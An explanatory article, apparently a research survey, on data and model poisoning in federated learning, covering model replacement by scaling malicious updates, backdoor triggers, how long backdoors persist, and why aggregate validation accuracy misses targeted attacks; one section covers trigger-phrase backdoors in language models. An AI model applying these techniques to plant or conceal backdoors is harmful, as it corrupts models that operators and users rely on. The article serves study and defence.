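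Their low losses come mainly from how the server samples clients. If 0.1% of clients are malicious and the server picks 50 per round, about 95% of rounds contain no malicious client, and honest clients can repair the damage during those rounds. If 20% are malicious, only about one round in 70,000 contains none.

The model-poisoning figures deserve less confidence, partly because the paper's introduction and results section disagree on FEMNIST. The introduction reports a larger loss from model poisoning than from data poisoning. The results section starts from 82.3% accuracy and reports the opposite, with losses of about 5 points for data poisoning and 2 for model poisoning. Model poisoning still does more harm per client on either set of figures, because it uses 0.01% of the 34,000 clients, which is three or four, while data poisoning uses 0.1%, which is 34. The harm per client is about fifty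 times greater on the introduction's figures and four times greater on those in the results section.

For the other two datasets, 0.01% of clients is less than one client (0.1 on CIFAR-10 and 0.5 on Purchase). Those figures must come from a different setup, such as one where a compromised client participates only occasionally.

The measure also favours the defender, because Shejwalkar and colleagues compare the best accuracy the model reached in any round, with and without the attack. If a malicious update destroys the model in round 300, the score from round 299 still counts. They note that one selected model poisoner prevents any further learning under a plain average. On FEMNIST, a model poisoner would first appear after 200 rounds on average, so the 73.4% may largely reflect how far training had got by then. To keep that accuracy, an operator would have to notice the damage and restore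 an earlier version of the model.

The experiments also selected only 25 to 50 clients per round, while real systems can select thousands. The Japanese Gboard run used 6,500 phones per round. If 0.01% of the available phones had been sending manipulated updates, nearly half of all rounds would have included at least one, and a plain average would probably have failed within the first few rounds. The number of clients per round makes little difference to data poisoning, because the malicious share of each round stays the same on average. The experiments are therefore much better evidence that plain averaging withstands data poisoning than that it withstands model poisoning. Against model poisoning, a server needs at least a limit on the size of each update, which kept accuracy losses to about a point or less in the same paper at these malicious shares.

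### What share of malicious clients is realistic?

Most research assumes a far larger share of malicious clients. According to Shejwalkar and colleagues, earlier studies of untargeted attacks, including a 2020 study by Fang and colleagues, typically assumed 20% to 50%, in systems of 50 to 100 clients that all took part in every round.

The main reason for such assumptions is to test the worst case. *Manipulating the Byzantine* (Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, 2021) allowed any malicious share below one half, because no aggregation rule can defeat an attacker who controls the majority, and gave some attackers knowledge of every honest client's update. The paper granted that an attacker with this knowledge has limited practical significance, but argued that studying one shows how severe the threat could become and lets a service provider test its aggregation rule. Shejwalkar was also the first author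 of the production-scale study a year later, and the two papers address different questions. A rule that survives 40% malicious clients should also survive 0.1%, but failure at 40% is weak evidence that the rule would fail in an ordinary deployment.

Shejwalkar and colleagues estimate that an attacker could realistically control at most about 0.1% of clients for data poisoning, which doesn't require breaking into the phone's software, and 0.01% for model poisoning. Larger shares would be too expensive. Gboard has about a billion installations, so controlling 25% of them would take 250 million phones, which would cost $6.25 billion at about $25 per cheap phone, before any engineering work. The attacker would also have to break into each phone, avoid malware scanners and keep up with changes to the app. Anyone with that much access could make more money from stolen passwords, advertising fraud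 or ransomware. An insider at the app's maker who could reach 10% or more of clients would probably control the server as well.

These limits are expert estimates drawn from surveys and discussions at a Google workshop, not from counts of compromised clients in a real system. Two of the paper's four authors worked at Google. The estimates also assume that the operator can keep out software that poses as many separate devices. If it can't, the price per phone no longer limits how many clients an attacker can control.

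The cost argument also weakens as systems get smaller. Shejwalkar and colleagues count even systems with a few thousand clients as cross-device. In a system with 1,000 clients, 20% is 200 phones, or $5,000 at their price. For Gboard, 0.01% of installations would be 100,000 phones, or $2.5 million, which a government or a large criminal group could afford. The same percentage limit therefore covers attacks of very different difficulty.

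Newer work still mostly uses high shares of malicious clients. *FedNIA* (2025) assumes only that malicious clients are fewer than half, and *AntiFLipper* (2025) tests its defence against label flipping only with 40% of clients malicious. In the 2025 benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, every client takes part in every round.

*XFED* (2026) comes closer to production conditions, with 10,000 clients and a server that picks 1% of them per round. Its model poisoning attack on the Purchase dataset had an impact, measured as lost accuracy, of 22.47 with 5% malicious clients and 73.22 with 20%, even though the server used a rule meant to filter out harmful updates. Evidently, a large population with sparse sampling doesn't protect a model once the malicious share reaches several percent. But the smallest share tested was 1%, a hundred times the limit that Shejwalkar and colleagues propose for model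 poisoning, so these experiments don't test their claim about smaller shares.

In cross-silo systems, a single participant can make up a percentage of clients that would look absurd for Gboard. For example, each of the five drug companies that refined OpenFold3 together is 20% of the clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues still consider model poisoning unlikely in these systems, for the reasons given earlier, and add that an attacker would risk criminal liability.

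One experiment tested data poisoning with 50 organisations that each collect data from many users. A small percentage of the users supplied poisoned data, either spread evenly over the organisations or concentrated in a few, and the effect on accuracy was negligible even with a plain average. The experiment didn't cover an organisation that deliberately poisons all of its own data. In a group of five, that organisation would carry a fifth of the total weight if the datasets were equally large, and possibly most of the weight for any class of data that the others rarely see.

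## How can a backdoor enter the global model without lowering its clean accuracy?

A client that plants a backdoor trains its copy of the model to do the ordinary task, using correct labels, and also to give the attacker's answer to any input that carries the trigger. If the global model moves close enough to that copy, it performs both tasks, and it keeps its clean accuracy because the malicious client also trained on the ordinary task.

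### Room for a second task

A model with two inputs is enough to show why the tasks need not conflict. Let $a$ be 1 for a picture of a truck and −1 for a picture of a bird, and let $b$ be 1 if the picture contains a certain sticker and 0 if it doesn't. The model computes

$$s = w_a\,a + w_b\,b$$

and answers "truck" if $s$ is positive and "bird" if it is negative. Suppose honest training has produced $w_a=3$ and $w_b=0$, and a malicious client changes $w_b$ to −5. A truck with the sticker now scores 3 − 5 = −2, so the model calls it a bird. A truck without the sticker still scores 3 and a bird still scores −3, because the new weight multiplies zero. Clean accuracy hasn't changed at all.

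A natural trigger such as green paint on a car takes slightly more machinery, because frogs are green too. The model needs a feature that responds only to the combination. With $c=1$ for cars and $g=1$ for green things (and 0 otherwise), the unit

$$h=\max(0,\;c+g-1)$$

equals 1 for a green car and 0 for a red car or a green frog. A weight on $h$ therefore changes the answer for green cars alone. Neural networks consist largely of units of this form.

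Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, attribute the success of backdoors partly to the vast capacity of modern networks. Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Attack of the Tails*, object that the earlier paper gave no evidence for this, but find it plausible because large networks can fit their training data perfectly even when the labels are random.

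Wang and colleagues also prove a version of the two-input argument for a whole layer. Let $x_j$ be the vector of numbers that enters the layer for example $j$, and let $\Delta$ be a change to the layer's weights. The attacker needs

$$\Delta x_j = 0 \ \text{ for ordinary examples}, \qquad \Delta x_j = v_j \ \text{ for triggered examples},$$

where $v_j$ is the shift in the layer's output that produces the attacker's answer. These equations have a solution whenever the vectors $x_j$ are linearly independent. That is a strong condition, because it fails as soon as there are more examples than the layer has inputs, and real datasets are usually much larger. The theorem shows that the two tasks can coexist, not that they always do. The same proof gives a minimum size for $\Delta$, which grows as triggered examples become more like ordinary ones. A distinctive trigger therefore needs less change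 to the network.

The malicious client's correctly labelled examples matter as much as its triggered ones. If the client trained only on triggered pictures labelled "bird", its model could fit them all by calling everything a bird. When Bagdasaryan and colleagues used a pattern of pixels as the trigger, the malicious client also needed 20,000 ordinary images, and without them its model classified most inputs as birds. Such a broad loss of accuracy would show up on any validation set.

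### Added patterns, natural features and rare inputs

Triggers differ in whether anyone has to alter the input and in how often honest clients hold similar inputs.

| Trigger | Examples | Similar inputs among honest clients |
|---|---|---|
| Added pattern | A block of altered pixels; a meaningless string in a question | Practically none |
| Natural feature | Green cars; a question that begins "Firstly" | Some, perhaps many |
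| Rare input | Aircraft in one airline's colours; an old style of handwriting | Few or none |

The trigger word "Firstly" comes from *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (2026), which compares it with inserted strings such as "cf" and "mn". Bagdasaryan and colleagues use "semantic backdoor" for any trigger present in the scene itself, including an unusual hat that only the attacker wears. A semantic trigger can therefore be secret even though nobody edits the photograph.

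A backdoor can use rare, natural inputs from the tail of the data distribution as triggers. Wang and colleagues call a set of labelled examples "$p$-edge-case" if each input $x$ in it has probability $P_X(x)\le p$ for some small $p>0$. A good model would normally classify such inputs correctly, but few people present them. In three separate tests, the malicious client labelled photographs of Southwest Airlines planes as trucks, sevens from nineteenth- and twentieth-century Swedish church records as ones, and positive tweets about the film director Yorgos Lanthimos as negative. The honest clients' standard datasets contained none of these examples.

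Rarity helps the attacker because honest clients without such pictures take no part in the vote over labels described in the previous section. To test this, Wang and colleagues gave honest clients a share of the same rare inputs with correct labels. In all five tasks, the attack weakened as that share rose from none to 50% and then 90%. It was still fairly strong at 50%, so a few honest clients with correctly labeled rare inputs don't reliably protect everyone else.

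### Why averaging dilutes a poisoned update

Training a two-task model is easy for the malicious client. The harder part is getting the global model to resemble it. Bagdasaryan and colleagues write the server's rule as

$$G_{t+1}=G_t+\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Delta_i ,$$

where $G_t$ is the global model, $n$ the number of all clients, $m$ the number selected for the round, $\Delta_i$ the update of client $i$ and $\eta$ the server learning rate. With 100 clients and a server learning rate of 1, each update counts for a hundredth, even if only ten clients take part. (Setting $\eta=n/m$, here 10, would give the plain average, in which each of the ten counts for a tenth.)

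Suppose one parameter is 2.0 in the global model and 2.3 in the malicious client's two-task model $X$. The client submits an update of 0.3, but the server adds only a hundredth of it, 0.003. Honest clients may undo even this small move towards the backdoor in later rounds.

If the client multiplies its update by 100 before sending it, the server adds 0.3 and the parameter lands on 2.3. In general, a client that sends $\frac{n}{\eta}(X-G_t)$ produces

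$$G_{t+1}=G_t+\frac{\eta}{n}\cdot\frac{n}{\eta}\,(X-G_t)+\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{\text{honest}}\Delta_i \;=\; X+\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{\text{honest}}\Delta_i .$$

Near the end of training, the honest clients' updates mostly cancel out, so the last term is small and the new global model is almost exactly $X$. Bagdasaryan and colleagues call this model replacement.

An availability attacker can enlarge an update in the same way, as with the reversed updates in the previous section. In a backdoor attack, however, the enlarged update moves the global model's parameters to those of a working model, whose accuracy on ordinary inputs depends almost entirely on how well the malicious client trained it.

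### The founding experiments

Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested model replacement on images and text. The image experiments used CIFAR-10, with non-IID data split among 100 clients, ten of which took part in each round. The attacker wanted the model to label certain cars as birds: green cars in one experiment (30 images in the dataset), cars with racing stripes in another (21 images), and cars in front of a vertically striped wall in a third (12 images). The malicious client trained on all but three images of each kind, and the honest clients had no images of these kinds.

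For text, "How To Backdoor Federated Learning" trained a next-word predictor on posts by 83,293 Reddit users. Each user was one client, and 100 clients took part in each round. The trigger was the beginning of a sentence, such as "pasta from Astoria is", and the attacker chose the word the model should predict next, "delicious".

In both tasks, one malicious client participating in one round was enough to plant the backdoor. Backdoor accuracy (the paper's name for the attack success rate) rose to almost 100% immediately and then declined gradually, while main-task accuracy was unaffected. Data poisoning by one client in one round failed to plant the backdoor. When the attacker planted ten sentences at once, the model completed each as intended at least 90% of the time, and its main-task accuracy fell by less than 1%.

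In other experiments, malicious clients took part whenever the server happened to select them. On CIFAR-10, an attacker controlling one of the 100 clients did as well as a data poisoner controlling 20. On the Reddit task, eight malicious clients (0.01% of the total) reached an average backdoor accuracy of 50%, which is high for next-word prediction, where ordinary accuracy peaks at about 20%.

The paper gives conflicting figures for how many clients a data poisoner would need to get the same result on Reddit, so the number is uncertain. The introduction gives 400 clients, or 0.5%, while the results section gives 2.5%, which would be about 2,080. The abstract of the version published in 2020 contains neither number, only the claim that model replacement "greatly outperforms" data poisoning. Model replacement needed far fewer clients by either figure, 50 times fewer by the first and about 260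 times fewer by the second.

The "almost 100%" success rate on CIFAR-10 comes from only a few original pictures. Bagdasaryan and colleagues held back three pictures of each kind of car and measured success on 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of them. The backdoor worked on pictures the attacker hadn't trained on, but the test gives little evidence of how well it would work on the full variety of green cars.

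*Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2018) reports a similar result from a different attack. The experiment used Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothes and shoes, and ten clients with IID data, all of which took part in every round. The attack's goal was to make the model classify one picture of a sandal as a sneaker. The single malicious client multiplied its update by ten to offset the averaging. From the fourth round on, the global model misclassified the picture with high confidence, but it still converged to good accuracy on the validation data.

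This attack is targeted, but it isn't a backdoor, because it has no trigger and affects one picture. It also preserves clean accuracy in a different way. In its basic form, the malicious client trains only on the chosen picture, and its own model does much worse on validation data than the global model. The nine honest clients repair the general damage in every round. The malicious client has to keep participating, though. Bagdasaryan and colleagues argue that an attack of this kind fades quickly once the client stops, whereas their own attack needs only one round.

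### Success without enlarged updates

Dilution protects the global model less than the first experiments imply. Wang and colleagues planted backdoors for rare inputs using only data poisoning. They report success with 0.5% to 1% of clients malicious, and fewer malicious contributions slowed the attack but did not stop it. Each diluted update moves the model only slightly, but these small changes add up if honest clients have no examples that push the model back.

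An update's influence also depends on the server's settings. In *SoK: Splitting the Trigger or Adding Attackers?*, Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026) used 100 clients and selected ten per round, like Bagdasaryan and colleagues, but took the plain average of the ten updates, so each counted for a tenth instead of a hundredth. Four malicious clients trained on pictures with an added pattern and sent updates of ordinary size over 200 rounds. With random selection, four clients send about 80 malicious updates in that time, compared with 20 for one client. On CIFAR-10, using four malicious clients instead of one raised the attack success rate by 35.5 percentage points, and adding malicious clients increased the success rate in every tested setting.

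Lian and colleagues repeated the attack against servers with different protective rules. The table gives clean accuracy and attack success for the same models, averaged over five runs.

| Server's rule | CIFAR-10: clean accuracy | CIFAR-10: attack success | Fashion-MNIST: clean accuracy | Fashion-MNIST: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping and noise | 86.6% | 71.5% | 89.0% | 66.2% |
| FLTrust | 86.5% | 20.6% | 87.6% | 2.7% |
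| Multi-Krum | 84.5% | 9.4% | 88.4% | 1.4% |
| FLAME | 81.5% | 27.7% | 87.3% | 1.7% |

Between the first two rules, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 differed by 0.15 points and attack success by 51 points. On both datasets, choosing the model with the highest clean accuracy out of the four would have meant releasing the one with the most effective backdoor. On the simpler MNIST digits, however, the attack failed under all four rules.

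Success rates from different papers are hard to compare. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reimplemented 14 attacks in a common benchmark and found errors in earlier code. Most attacks added the trigger after the program had rescaled the picture, which an attacker with access only to the picture cannot do. One influential study trained and tested its backdoor on the same data. Some newer attacks also compute a pattern that exploits the model's existing weaknesses. On CIFAR-10, one such pattern made the model misclassify up to 60% of test images before the attacker had poisoned anything, so an attack success rate can count as evidence of a backdoor only when compared with the rate on the unpoisoned model.

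### Why backdoors fade

In the two-input model, honest training would never remove the backdoor, because the gradient for $w_b$ is proportional to $b$, which is zero in every honest picture. In real networks, the weights that produce a backdoor usually also affect the output on ordinary inputs, so honest updates keep changing them. *Neurotoxin* (2022) explains this with a single weight that the attacker has set to a useful value. In each round after the attacker leaves, an honest update may push the weight back, so the probability that it still has the attacker's value keeps falling.

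The next-word predictor trained on Reddit posts came closer to the two-input case. Word vectors (the lists of numbers that represent each word) made up 94% of its parameters, and a client changes only the vectors of words that occur in its own data. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that backdoors with unusual trigger sentences lasted longer than those with common ones such as "like driving", though even the "like driving" backdoor stayed effective for more than 20 rounds. Among the image backdoors, the one for striped walls lasted longer than the one for green cars, probably because honest clients had more pictures resembling green cars.

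Whether a backdoor lasts also depends on when it is planted. Early in training, honest clients' updates are large and similar, so they overwrite whatever a malicious client has added. Later, the honest updates reflect differences in the clients' own data and mostly cancel out. In a 10,000-round training run on Reddit data, backdoors planted in the very early rounds disappeared quickly, while those planted after round 1,000 tended to last.

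Dao and colleagues measured how long backdoors survive under plain averaging. A tenth of the clients were malicious for the first 300 rounds, and only honest clients trained for the next 300. The lifespan in the table is the number of those later rounds for which the attack success rate stayed above 50%.

| Trigger | CIFAR-10: success at end of attack | CIFAR-10: lifespan | FEMNIST: success at end of attack | FEMNIST: lifespan |
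|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed added pattern | 58.2% | 263 | 65.2% | 48 |
| Rare inputs | 46.6% | 0 | 91.6% | 198 |
| Pattern computed from the model | 100.0% | 299 | 97.6% | 299 |

Dao and colleagues conclude that rare-input backdoors generally outlast fixed patterns. The CIFAR-10 figures seem to contradict this, but the rare-input backdoor there was already below 50% success when the attack ended, so its lifespan was zero by definition, regardless of how fast it faded. The computed pattern lasted 299 rounds, practically the whole observation period, but part of its success never depended on poisoning.

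A higher server learning rate lets poisoned updates plant a backdoor faster, but it also lets honest updates remove the backdoor faster once the poisoning stops. At a rate of 0.1, the fixed-pattern backdoor took longer to plant but lasted longer. Dao and colleagues recommend 0.4 to 0.6 as a compromise.

More malicious updates also make a backdoor last longer. In a test with enlarged updates, Lian and colleagues compared four malicious clients that each contributed once with one client that contributed once. The four clients were ahead by only 4 points right after the attack, but by 22.8 points after 100 honest rounds. One client that contributed four times came within about 6 points of the four clients, so the number of contributions mattered more than the number of attackers.

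There is less evidence on whether backdoors fade after malicious clients leave than the number of papers suggests. Of the 19 studies of coordinated backdoors that Lian and colleagues reviewed, 12 reported no period in which only honest clients trained, so their success rates show how well a backdoor works while malicious clients keep renewing it. *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) did include such a period, removing the malicious clients after round 400. Two older backdoors then declined gradually, while the one the paper proposes stayed highly effective.

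Fading protects users only if training continues and they receive the newer model. A model that the operator has already released keeps its backdoor.

### Language models

Large language models can acquire backdoors in the same way. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) trained a small model, without federated learning, to answer factual questions correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. In some training examples, the phrase "Quartz ledger:" came before the question, and the model was taught to agree with the user. Afterwards, the model followed the wrong suggestion in nearly all prompts with the phrase. Without the phrase, it answered about 88% of questions correctly, the same as before.

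In federated training of large language models, clients usually fine-tune an already trained model on their own data. There is little evidence yet on what malicious clients can achieve during this fine-tuning, and *FedGraph* (2026) describes the question as underexplored. *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026) tested backdoors in federated question-answering models and found that the backdoored models' answers to ordinary questions were nearly indistinguishable in quality from those of clean models. In that study, however, the attacker is the server, which controls the global model directly and doesn't have to overcome averaging. The result supports the two-task explanation for large language models, but it can't show how many malicious clients an attacker would need.

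Later training can also remove backdoors from language models. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025), which again studied ordinary training by one owner, fine-tuned two backdoored models on clean data. The attack success rate of a simple added trigger fell to 0% in a model with 1.5 billion parameters and to below 5% in one with about a billion. Triggers optimised for durability survived this fine-tuning.

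## Why does aggregate validation accuracy hide a targeted attack?

Aggregate validation accuracy weights every validation example equally, so an attack lowers it only in proportion to the share of examples it affects. That share is large for an availability attack, small for a targeted one, and possibly zero for a backdoor with a secret trigger. In *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) consider untargeted attacks easier to detect because they reduce overall performance, although a weak one can also go unnoticed.

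### Accuracy as a weighted sum

Divide the validation set into slices, such as its classes. If slice $s$ contains a share $q_s$ of the examples and the model gets a share $a_s$ of them right, its overall accuracy is

$$A=\sum_s q_s\,a_s .$$

Suppose an attack lowers accuracy on one slice from $a$ to $b$ and changes nothing else. Overall accuracy then falls by

$$q\,(a-b).$$

If 100 of 1,000 validation photographs show trucks and recall for trucks drops from 90% to 60%, the model makes 30 more errors and its overall accuracy falls by 3 percentage points. The fall can't exceed the targeted examples' share of the validation set, because accuracy on those examples can drop by at most 100 percentage points. An attack on 0.1% of the validation set therefore lowers overall accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points, even if the model gets every targeted example wrong.

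Aggregate accuracy can hide failures on small subsets of data even without an attacker. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, a 2019 paper on models that read medical scans, found performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subsets that nobody had labelled. Larger subsets can dominate recall as well as accuracy, so scoring each class separately doesn't always reveal these failures. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, reports that accuracy on the worst-served group often diverges sharply from the average and that industry leaderboards rarely publish the breakdown.

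### Noise in the score

A validation set is a sample, and another sample would give a slightly different score. The standard error measures the typical size of this chance variation. For a model with 90% accuracy and 10,000 independent examples, it is

$$\sqrt{\frac{A(1-A)}{N}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.9\times 0.1}{10{,}000}}=0.003,$$

or 0.3 percentage points.

Usually the operator wants to know whether a new model is worse than an earlier one, and scores both on the same examples. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem in checking whether faster versions of language models have lost accuracy. An unusually hard set of examples lowers both scores, so part of the noise cancels out in the difference. Only the examples that one model gets right and the other gets wrong show which model is better. If these make up a share $p$ of the $N$ examples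 and the two models are equally accurate overall, the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{p/N}$. With 4% disagreement on 10,000 examples, this is 0.2 percentage points.

Treating each disagreement as a coin toss gives the same result. The models disagree on 400 examples, so if neither is better, the old model should win about 200, give or take 10. Each extra win for one model is also a loss for the other, so the gap between their totals typically varies by 20 examples, or 0.2% of the set. An operator who treated the scores as independent would calculate a standard error of 0.42 points and overlook some real losses.

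McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, uses these disagreements to decide whether a difference is larger than chance would explain. Kübler and colleagues use a one-sided version that only looks for losses. If the operator accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm, the old model has to win about 217 of the 400 disagreements to 183. The chance of detecting a true loss of size $\delta$ is approximately

$$1-\Phi\!\left(1.645-\delta\sqrt{N/p}\right),$$

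where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$.

Under this formula, small validation sets make differences in accuracy hard to detect. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) gives the example of two models that disagree on 10% of examples and differ by 2 points in accuracy. A significance test needs about 2,000 examples to detect the difference nearly 80% of the time. With only 500, the test usually misses it, and the differences that do reach significance overstate the true one by a factor of 1.9 on average.

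The test also needs a model to compare with, and the operator has no copy of the model that honest clients alone would have trained. The operator can use the previous release instead, but if honest training has since raised accuracy by 0.5 points and an attack has lowered it by 0.3 points, the operator sees only a gain of 0.2 points.

### Four attacks, one validation set

The table applies this to a validation set of 10,000 examples. It assumes that the models disagree on 4% of examples, except for the uniform loss, where it assumes 9% because that loss alone makes them disagree on at least 5%.

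| Effect of the attack | Extra errors | Fall in accuracy | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every class loses 5 points | 500 | 5 points | Almost 100% |
| One class in 10 loses 30 points of recall | 300 | 3 points | Almost 100% |
| One class in 100 loses 30 points of recall | 30 | 0.3 points | 44% |
| Green cars become birds | At most 5 | At most 0.05 points | At most 8% |
| Trucks with a secret sticker become birds | 0 | 0 | 5% |

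The uniform loss is a mild availability attack, but it would still be noticeable on a validation set a tenth of this size. The attack on one class in ten is targeted, but that class makes up enough of the validation set for the damage to show in aggregate accuracy. So when there are few classes, aggregate accuracy can reveal a severe targeted attack, provided the operator has an uncompromised model to compare with.

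With 100 classes, an equally severe attack on one class lowers accuracy by a tenth as much as it would with 10. The operator would need about 27,000 examples for an 80% chance of detecting it, which is realistic for some tasks. Kübler and colleagues report that they can confirm losses as small as 0.3% with their tests.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues used 30 green cars, which make up 0.05% of CIFAR-10's 60,000 images. A random sample of 10,000 would contain about five. If the attack turns all five from correct to incorrect, accuracy falls by 0.05 percentage points, a quarter of the standard error. Detecting a drop that small 80% of the time would take about a million labelled examples. Measuring recall for cars wouldn't help much either, because only one car in 200 is green. Recall would fall by at most half a percentage point, which is less than the standard error for a thousand cars.

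In the last row, no validation example has the sticker, so $q=0$ and $q(a-b)$ is zero however the model classifies trucks that do have it. The 5% chance of detection is the false-alarm rate, which is the same for a model with no backdoor and doesn't change with a larger validation set.

### More examples or different ones

Suppose the operator somehow obtains five pictures of trucks with the right sticker, and the backdoor works half the time. The chance that at least one of the five comes out as a bird is

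$$1-0.5^5\approx 97\% .$$

Five pictures of the kind the attacker targeted would reveal an attack that ten thousand, or even ten million, other pictures could not. One error among the five might be an accident, since an unpoisoned model with 90% accuracy makes at least one mistake on five pictures 41% of the time. But it would seldom mistake a truck for a bird. If it does so for 1% of trucks, the chance of seeing this error at least once among five trucks is only about 5%.

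The five green cars in the validation set are enough to expose that backdoor. An operator who looked at those five pictures separately would see that the model labels them all as birds, but five errors barely change an average that includes 9,995 other pictures. This check wouldn't work for the sticker backdoor until somebody found or guessed the trigger, because there would be no pictures with the sticker to score separately.

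Collecting more data from the same source helps only if that source contains the trigger. When a share $q$ of the source's examples contain it, the chance that $N$ random examples include none is $(1-q)^N$. For green cars, this chance is 61% with 1,000 examples and 0.7% with 10,000. For a sticker that only the attacker has, it is 100% for any $N$. Rare-input backdoors fall in between. Photographs of one airline's planes, for example, are plentiful but may be missing from the standard datasets.

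The share of validation inputs that contain the trigger doesn't limit the harm in use, because the attacker decides how often the trigger appears after deployment. If the trigger is a sticker, the attacker can put it on every truck they drive past a camera. The validation score weights triggered inputs by how often they appeared in data the operator collected earlier.

### When dogs become cats

In *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems*, Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues (2020) measured how much a source-to-target label flip affects overall accuracy. They divided each dataset evenly and at random among 50 clients, so the data were IID. Five clients took part in each of 200 rounds, and the results are averages over ten runs.

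On CIFAR-10, when 40% of clients relabelled their dog images as cats, overall accuracy fell from 78.3% to 74.4%, while recall for dogs fell from roughly 70% to zero. Someone who knew the unpoisoned score would notice the 3.9-point loss but would be unlikely to guess that the model no longer recognises any dogs. Without that score for comparison, they might just think the model was slightly mediocre.

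Dogs are a tenth of the test images, so losing 70 points of recall on them should have lowered accuracy by 7 points. It fell by only 4, so the model must have gained 3 points on other classes. An unpoisoned model misclassifies some cats as dogs, and a model that never predicts "dog" can't make that error. These gains offset part of the damage in aggregate accuracy.

The malicious clients achieved this with less than half the votes overall, but because each round had only five clients, they formed a majority in about 31% of rounds. The resemblance between the two animals may also have helped, because training on honest clients' pictures of cats makes the model more likely to label similar-looking pictures "cat".

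The change in accuracy is much harder to see when a smaller share of clients is malicious. The table shows the changes in recall, in percentage points, when 10% of clients are malicious. The last column divides their sum by ten because each dataset's test set has ten classes of equal size.

| Flipped labels | Attacked class | Class it is mistaken for | Other eight classes, summed | Overall accuracy |
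|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane to bird | −6.28 | +1.58 | +0.34 | −0.4 |
| Car to truck | −6.22 | +2.28 | +0.16 | −0.4 |
| Dog to cat | −6.12 | +3.00 | +0.17 | −0.3 |
| Trouser to dress | −2.23 | +0.25 | +0.01 | −0.2 |
| Coat to shirt | −9.96 | +2.40 | +0.09 | −0.7 |
| Shirt to T-shirt | −8.87 | +2.59 | +0.20 | −0.6 |

The top three rows are CIFAR-10 and the others are Fashion-MNIST. In every row, the class that gained the false labels also gained recall. For dogs and cats, this gain offset about half the loss. The other eight classes hardly changed, which confirms that the attack is targeted. Tolpegin and colleagues add that such attacks become much stealthier in datasets with 100 or more classes, as expected from the arithmetic above.

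The score also depends on which round the operator checks. When the malicious clients joined only after round 75, recall for dogs at the end of training was 57.5% if at least one of them took part in the last round and 73.1% if none did. For coats, the figures were 51.5% and 89.6%. With 10% malicious clients and five clients chosen per round, about 58% of rounds contain only honest clients, so a check after one of those rounds can give a higher score than a check one round earlier or later. When the malicious clients left after round 75, recall recovered and the final model was about as good as an unpoisoned one. A validation score therefore applies only to the model tested, so the operator should test the one they intend to release.

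### Backdoors in measured accuracy

Label flipping harms inputs that the validation set contains. In *The Impact of Data Distribution on Fairness and Robustness in Federated Learning*, Ozdayi and Kantarcioglu (2021) tested a trigger that is absent from the validation set, a small plus sign added to the corner of a picture. One of ten clients was malicious. They also varied how unevenly the classes were spread over the clients, using a parameter $\alpha$ that is smaller when clients' data differ more. All figures are averages over five runs.

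| Dataset | $\alpha$ | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy with backdoor | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 1.0 | 90.1% | 89.9% | 64.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.5 | 89.1% | 89.6% | 69.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.25 | 88.0% | 88.5% | 77.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 76.5% | 75.7% | 89.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 75.2% | 74.6% | 90.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 72.3% | 71.8% | 91.5% |

In two of the six comparisons, the backdoored models were slightly more accurate than the clean ones, presumably by chance. The largest drop in accuracy was 0.8 points, on CIFAR-10 with $\alpha=1$. In that setting, the standard deviation across runs was 0.76 points without the attack and 0.34 with it, so a 0.8-point gap between one clean run and one backdoored run would be unremarkable. An operator normally trains the model only once, so they can't average out this variation over several runs of each kind,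 as a researcher can.

Differences between honest clients affected accuracy more than the attack did. With no attacker, lowering $\alpha$ from 1 to 0.25 reduced accuracy by 2.1 points on Fashion-MNIST and 4.3 points on CIFAR-10. An operator who saw accuracy fall by a point would have good reason to suspect a change in the mix of clients before a backdoor.

Newer attacks follow the same pattern. In one experiment from *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, a single malicious client out of 200 took part every tenth round. With non-IID data, the attack succeeded on 95.71% of triggered CIFAR-10 images and did not affect main-task accuracy. *BadPromptFL* (2025), which covers federated prompt training for image-text models, concludes that its backdoor would be very hard to detect through standard performance monitoring. Subramanian, Khan and Islam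 (2026), in *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces*, still describe backdoors as difficult to detect under regular evaluation. Researchers who propose an attack have an interest in showing that it is stealthy, but Ozdayi and Kantarcioglu found the same thing while studying the effect of client data.

### Averages over clients

Federated evaluation, in which clients score the model on their own data, can cover inputs that the operator's validation set lacks. But an average over clients dilutes harm to a small group in the same way as an average over examples. If $m$ out of $K$ clients each lose $d$ points of accuracy, the average falls by

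$$\frac{m}{K}\,d .$$

Sun and colleagues used a dataset of handwritten digits from 3,383 people, with roughly 100 images each. The attacker wanted the model to read 7s as 1s, but only the 7s written by 30 chosen people, about 300 images in all. Each of the 30 has about ten 7s, so their own accuracy can fall by up to 10 points. The average over all clients falls by at most 30/3,383 × 10, or 0.09 points. Even if the model failed on everything those 30 people wrote, the average would fall by less than 1 point.

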